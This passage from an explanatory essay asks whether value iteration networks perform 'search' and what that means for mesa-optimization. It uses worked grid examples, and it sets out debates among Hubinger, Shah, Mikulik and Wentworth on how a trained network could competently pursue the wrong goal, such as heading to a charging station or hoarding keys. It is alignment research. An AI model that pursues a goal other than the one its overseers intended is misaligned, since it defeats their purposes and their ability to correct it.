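That fits the calculation view well, and computing powers of the graph's adjacency matrix is a standard calculation that does the same job. This matrix has a 1 for every pair of vertices that an edge joins, and its powers count the ways to get from one vertex to another in a given number of steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can use an equivalent method to tell which vertices are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. Saparov and colleagues use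 the word "search" for a very similar computation, as does the theoretical paper *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026). Its proof also has layers that double the distance covered, by splitting each longer path into two pieces that earlier layers have already handled.

Saparov and colleagues' models didn't always merge the largest sets available. This may explain why a model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could look 13 or 14 steps ahead but no further. The task also became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger models did not learn it more reliably. These were small models trained only on graphs, so the result is weak evidence about how well a large language model would perform.

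Ye and colleagues attribute some of these failures to training graphs that are too large for the model. A model learns the algorithm from graphs that fit within its 3^L steps, but from larger ones it learns a rule of thumb based on how many edges each vertex has. When the training data was limited to graphs that fit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. DT-VIN likewise got worse when it was trained to give an answer before the goal's effect could have arrived.

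A transformer can also answer correctly on grids without propagating information from vertex to vertex. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs of vertices in grid graphs, but poor results on graphs made of separate chains. The suggested reason is that a model can assign something like coordinates to the vertices of a grid and compare them. If every edge pointed right or down, for instance, one vertex could reach another exactly when the second was no further left and no higher up. A set of separate chains has no such simple layout. High accuracy on open grids is therefore weak evidence of value iteration or any other form of propagation, and winding mazes are a better test.

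## What the answer changes for goals learned by a network

A network can be good at finding routes but plan them to the wrong destination. Hubinger and colleagues worry more generally that a trained model could competently pursue a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. Some of the arguments for this worry concern how the model finds its plans, but others concern only what the plans aim at, and these hold whether or not Bellman sweeps are search.

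### Arguments that need search and arguments that don't

Vlad Mikulik, a coauthor of the paper, has since said in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, that he is happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers. He keeps the separate claim that their goals generally differ from the reward used in training.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asks in a reply to Mikulik why it matters whether an agent searches internally. For Shah, the risk is that the agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't. Shah thinks most readers of the 2019 paper picture an agent with an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function, and would rather they worried about any agent whose behaviour can be explained as pursuing the wrong goal. A value iteration network (VIN) with the wrong reward map would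 fit that description whether or not its sweeps count as search.

Evan Hubinger defended the narrower definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that researchers want to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and that this is hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Hubinger expects training to find search because search generalizes well and is relatively simple.

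Hubinger and colleagues support this expectation with a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different instances, such as N mazes, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a model that can supply x bits by itself on every instance costs f(x) bits, and training has to spread the rest over all N instances. Each instance then gets

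(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. For illustration, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With four instances the best x is 2, which gives 26 bits, hardly more than the 25 that training supplies when x is 0. With twenty instances the best x is 10, which gives 10 bits instead of 5. The more varied the environment, the more it pays to have a model that works out its own plans.

This formula doesn't depend on how the model supplies its x bits. On the nine-cell grid, value iteration picks the one optimal policy out of 4,096, which is 12 halvings, or 12 bits, and it can do this again on every new map. The sweeps supply those 12 bits whether they count as search or calculation. The argument therefore requires only a compact rule that plans afresh for each instance, which is a weaker requirement than search in the strict sense.

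What we mean by "search" does affect estimates of how much computation a learned planner needs. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* grants that search processes may be the most compact programs, but points out that modern training fixes the amount of computation and doesn't strongly favour short programs. This is a serious objection to expecting training to produce a planner that goes through plans one at a time. It is much weaker against sweeps, which find the best plan without generating the others. Someone who pictures only enumeration could therefore underestimate how easily training might produce a planner for a small, fully mapped world. Sweeps don't reduce computation in this way where nobody can list the states, as in chess.

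### A value iteration network and the definition of an optimizer

The definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues give has several parts, and a VIN meets some of them more clearly than others.

| Part of the definition | In a VIN |
|---|---|
| The process is internal | Yes, the rounds run between reading the map and choosing a move |
| The process is a search | Disputed |
| It covers outputs, policies, plans or similar | Each round compares single moves and never writes out a whole plan |
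| It looks for elements that score high | Each round keeps the highest Q-value, but the final layer need not choose the matching move |
| The system explicitly represents the objective | The reward map looks like one |

Even someone who accepts every row might not call a VIN a mesa-optimizer, because its designers built in the sweeps and training supplied only the weights. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement as a possible safeguard, in which programmers write the optimization algorithm and only the objective is learned. Training is less likely to produce a planner in a model that already has one.

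Readers asked how this would help if the danger lies in the objective. One answer was that programmers would at least know where to find the objective, whereas in a large recurrent network that had learned to optimize, they would have to work out which weights represented it. VINs and gated path planning networks (GPPNs) differ in the same way. A GPPN is the better candidate for a mesa-optimizer because any planning algorithm it runs is learned, but it has no part labeled "reward".

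In another online discussion of the same work, one reader doubted that powerful systems need search, and thought that learned heuristics, meaning rules for acting without planning, could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Someone else offered a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. After ten turns, the first bit of the hash decides the winner. The only known way to play well is to work through the possible continuations. Value iteration would not reduce the work, because different sequences of letters almost never lead to the same hash. The first reader conceded the point and limited the claim to realistic tasks, but could not say exactly what those were.

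In the same discussion, the first reader then said that standard learning algorithms, such as following a gradient in supervised learning, don't seem like search. But they aren't just a bag of heuristics, and they have a clearly separate objective, so the first reader thought they fit the account of mesa-optimization well enough. The other participant disagreed about search, citing the exploration in reinforcement learning and a child's trial and error with logic puzzles. The first reader accepted that reinforcement learning with rare rewards looks like search, as does using a model to simulate the consequences of actions.

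In the first reader's view, a system that doesn't divide cleanly into an objective and a set of abilities would undercut the story. Such a system might be very capable in new situations without pursuing any single goal there. Whether a system divides cleanly in this way seems a better test than the search clause. Gradient descent and exact value iteration both pass it, whether or not they count as search.

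### Moving the goal on the nine-cell grid

To see how cleanly the goal separates from the rest of the program, we can move it from C1 to A3 and change nothing else. Entering A3 now pays 1 and ends the task, while C1 becomes an ordinary open cell. The sweeps start from zeros again:

| Sweep | A1 (start) | A2 | B3 | C3 | C2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
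| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The start reaches its correct value of 0.9 after two sweeps, and the whole map is correct after four.

Now suppose the robot has only a stored table of the best moves for the old goal. From A1 it still reaches the new goal at A3, because the old route to C1 passes through there. Anyone who tested only that starting position would think the table had adapted. But when the robot starts at B3, next to the new goal, it walks away towards C1. A fair test therefore needs several starting positions and several goals.

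Passing such a test doesn't show that a network plans. The ordinary convolutional network that Tamar and colleagues trained also received the goal as an input, and nearly always reached it on small new maps. Changing the input tests only whether behaviour depends on the goal we supply. We have to change something inside the network to find out whether it has an objective of its own that someone could replace.

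### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

John Wentworth, who defined search as a process that turns goals into plans, has proposed deliberately replacing the goals of trained models. If a model contains a general-purpose search process, researchers would find the part that holds its current goal and write in their own. They would still have to work out what the new goal should be, which Wentworth considers hard, but the goal that training produced would no longer matter.

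Shah doubts that the models we care about will contain such a process. Shah calls the idea that they will a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. A model limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work would be deciding which plans to consider, so a new target might not help much.

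Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean guessing and checking, and gave A* as an example. Shah answered that replacing the goal in A* would also require replacing the heuristic, the estimate of remaining cost. Wentworth thought a program could generate new heuristics automatically, for instance by ignoring the walls of a maze, and that the methods for generating them depend more on the environment than on the goal.

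Value iteration avoids this difficulty because it starts from zeros and computes its own estimates for the goal in the reward map, so nothing from the old goal is left over. A VIN also has a known place to edit the goal, its reward map. A planner that kept its old values would still adapt to the new goal, but only after enough updates to correct them, like the routers that took nine rounds to find their new routes.

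Shah was also concerned about where the goal is located in a larger system. If a model calls a planner as a subroutine, the part that decides which problems to send it is the part that matters. Wentworth proposed changing only the outermost call and leaving the model free to set itself smaller problems along the way. Shah accepted that this design was plausible, but still expected trained systems to be closely tuned to their domains and to use search only in a minor role.

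The VIN that Tamar and colleagues built for Wikipedia is close to what Shah expects, because a separate policy chose the links and the planner improved the results only slightly. Editing the planner's reward map would probably have had a similarly small effect, since the policy also received the query directly.

Networks without a labelled reward map are harder to retarget. The edits to Sokoban networks inserted routes directly, whereas Wentworth's proposal requires giving the network a new goal and letting it find the route.

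### Walls in the reward map

A VIN's reward map represents the goal and also compensates for transition weights that can't represent walls. Tamar and colleagues note that the network still planned successful routes "by appropriately shaping the reward". They wanted the network to learn a decision problem whose best plan would also be useful in the real one, and didn't require the learned rewards to match the true ones.

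For example, suppose the goal in the nine-cell grid is back at C1, and the planner's transitions let the robot move in all four directions, even through walls. The task still ends at the goal, and the reward is 1 at C1 and 0 everywhere else. The best plan from A1 then goes straight through the wall at B1 and is worth 0.9, while the real route along the corridor is worth 0.59049.

If the wall cells have a negative reward w, the shortcut is worth w + 0.9, and the corridor is the better plan when w is below about −0.31. Every value below that gives the same routes on this map, so we can't tell from the correct moves whether w should be −0.5 or −5.

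The −0.5 on this map is there because the robot can't get through walls. A reader might mistake it for an aversion to walls, but the task has no penalty for touching one. In the reinforcement learning version that Tamar and colleagues tested, falling into a hole carried a penalty of 1, so a negative number at a hole could be part of the goal, even though it could look identical to the wall's number in a plot.

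The mixture also makes the map risky to edit. Suppose someone raises the goal's reward from 1 to 5 to make the robot value it more, but leaves the walls at −0.5. In the real task, the goal gives the only reward, so multiplying it by five should not change the optimal routes. In the planner's version, the shortcut is now worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4 and the corridor only about 2.95, so the robot drives into the wall.

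Clearing the map causes the same trouble. If someone sets the reward to 1 at C2 and to 0 in every other cell, the planner's best route from A1 takes three moves through the walls and is worth 0.81. The real route takes five moves and is worth 0.6561. The safe edit is to move the goal's reward without changing its size or any of the other numbers.

The Dynamic Transition VIN computes a separate kernel for each cell, so it can represent walls in its transitions, which makes it less necessary to encode them in the reward map. But its training doesn't force it to keep transitions and rewards separate.

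### Good routes to the wrong target

Suppose a VIN also receives an image that marks a charging station, and in every training map the station is in the goal cell. A reward for reaching the station then produces the same moves as a reward for reaching the goal, so nothing in training favours one reward over the other.

On a new map, the goal is at C1 and the charging station is at A3. If the network has learned to reward the station, it finds the routes shown in the table for the goal at A3. A robot at C2, one step from the real goal, turns round, follows the corridor correctly and parks at the station. Moving the reward in the internal map would help, but moving the 1 in the goal image wouldn't, because the network ignores that image.

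A convolutional network could learn the same mistake without any sweeps, and it would have no reward map to correct. So the danger in this example is the same whether or not sweeps count as search, but a separate, editable objective makes the mistake much easier to fix. Tamar and colleagues' grid experiments couldn't have revealed such an error, because the goal had its own image in both training and testing and no other object was paired with it.

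Mikulik discusses a proposed experiment in a grid world with keys and chests. The agent earns its reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. If keys are scarce in training, an agent that just gathers keys will do well. If keys were plentiful after training, it would keep collecting them even when it had enough. Matthew Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hard-coded ones, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally. Mikulik thought that a positive result would be a good demonstration of a model learning the wrong goal, but wouldn't by itself show that the model was a mesa-optimizer. A small network that does no search could also learn to walk to the nearest key.

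With a VIN, researchers could inspect the reward map as well as the behaviour. But a VIN that plans only over cells has no state for "holding a key", so even one that had learned the right goal might put a reward on keys to make the agent fetch one before it goes to a chest. The map is more informative when the agent already holds a key for every chest and the network's input shows how many keys it has. If the map still rewards keys then, the network has learned to collect them whether or not they open anything.
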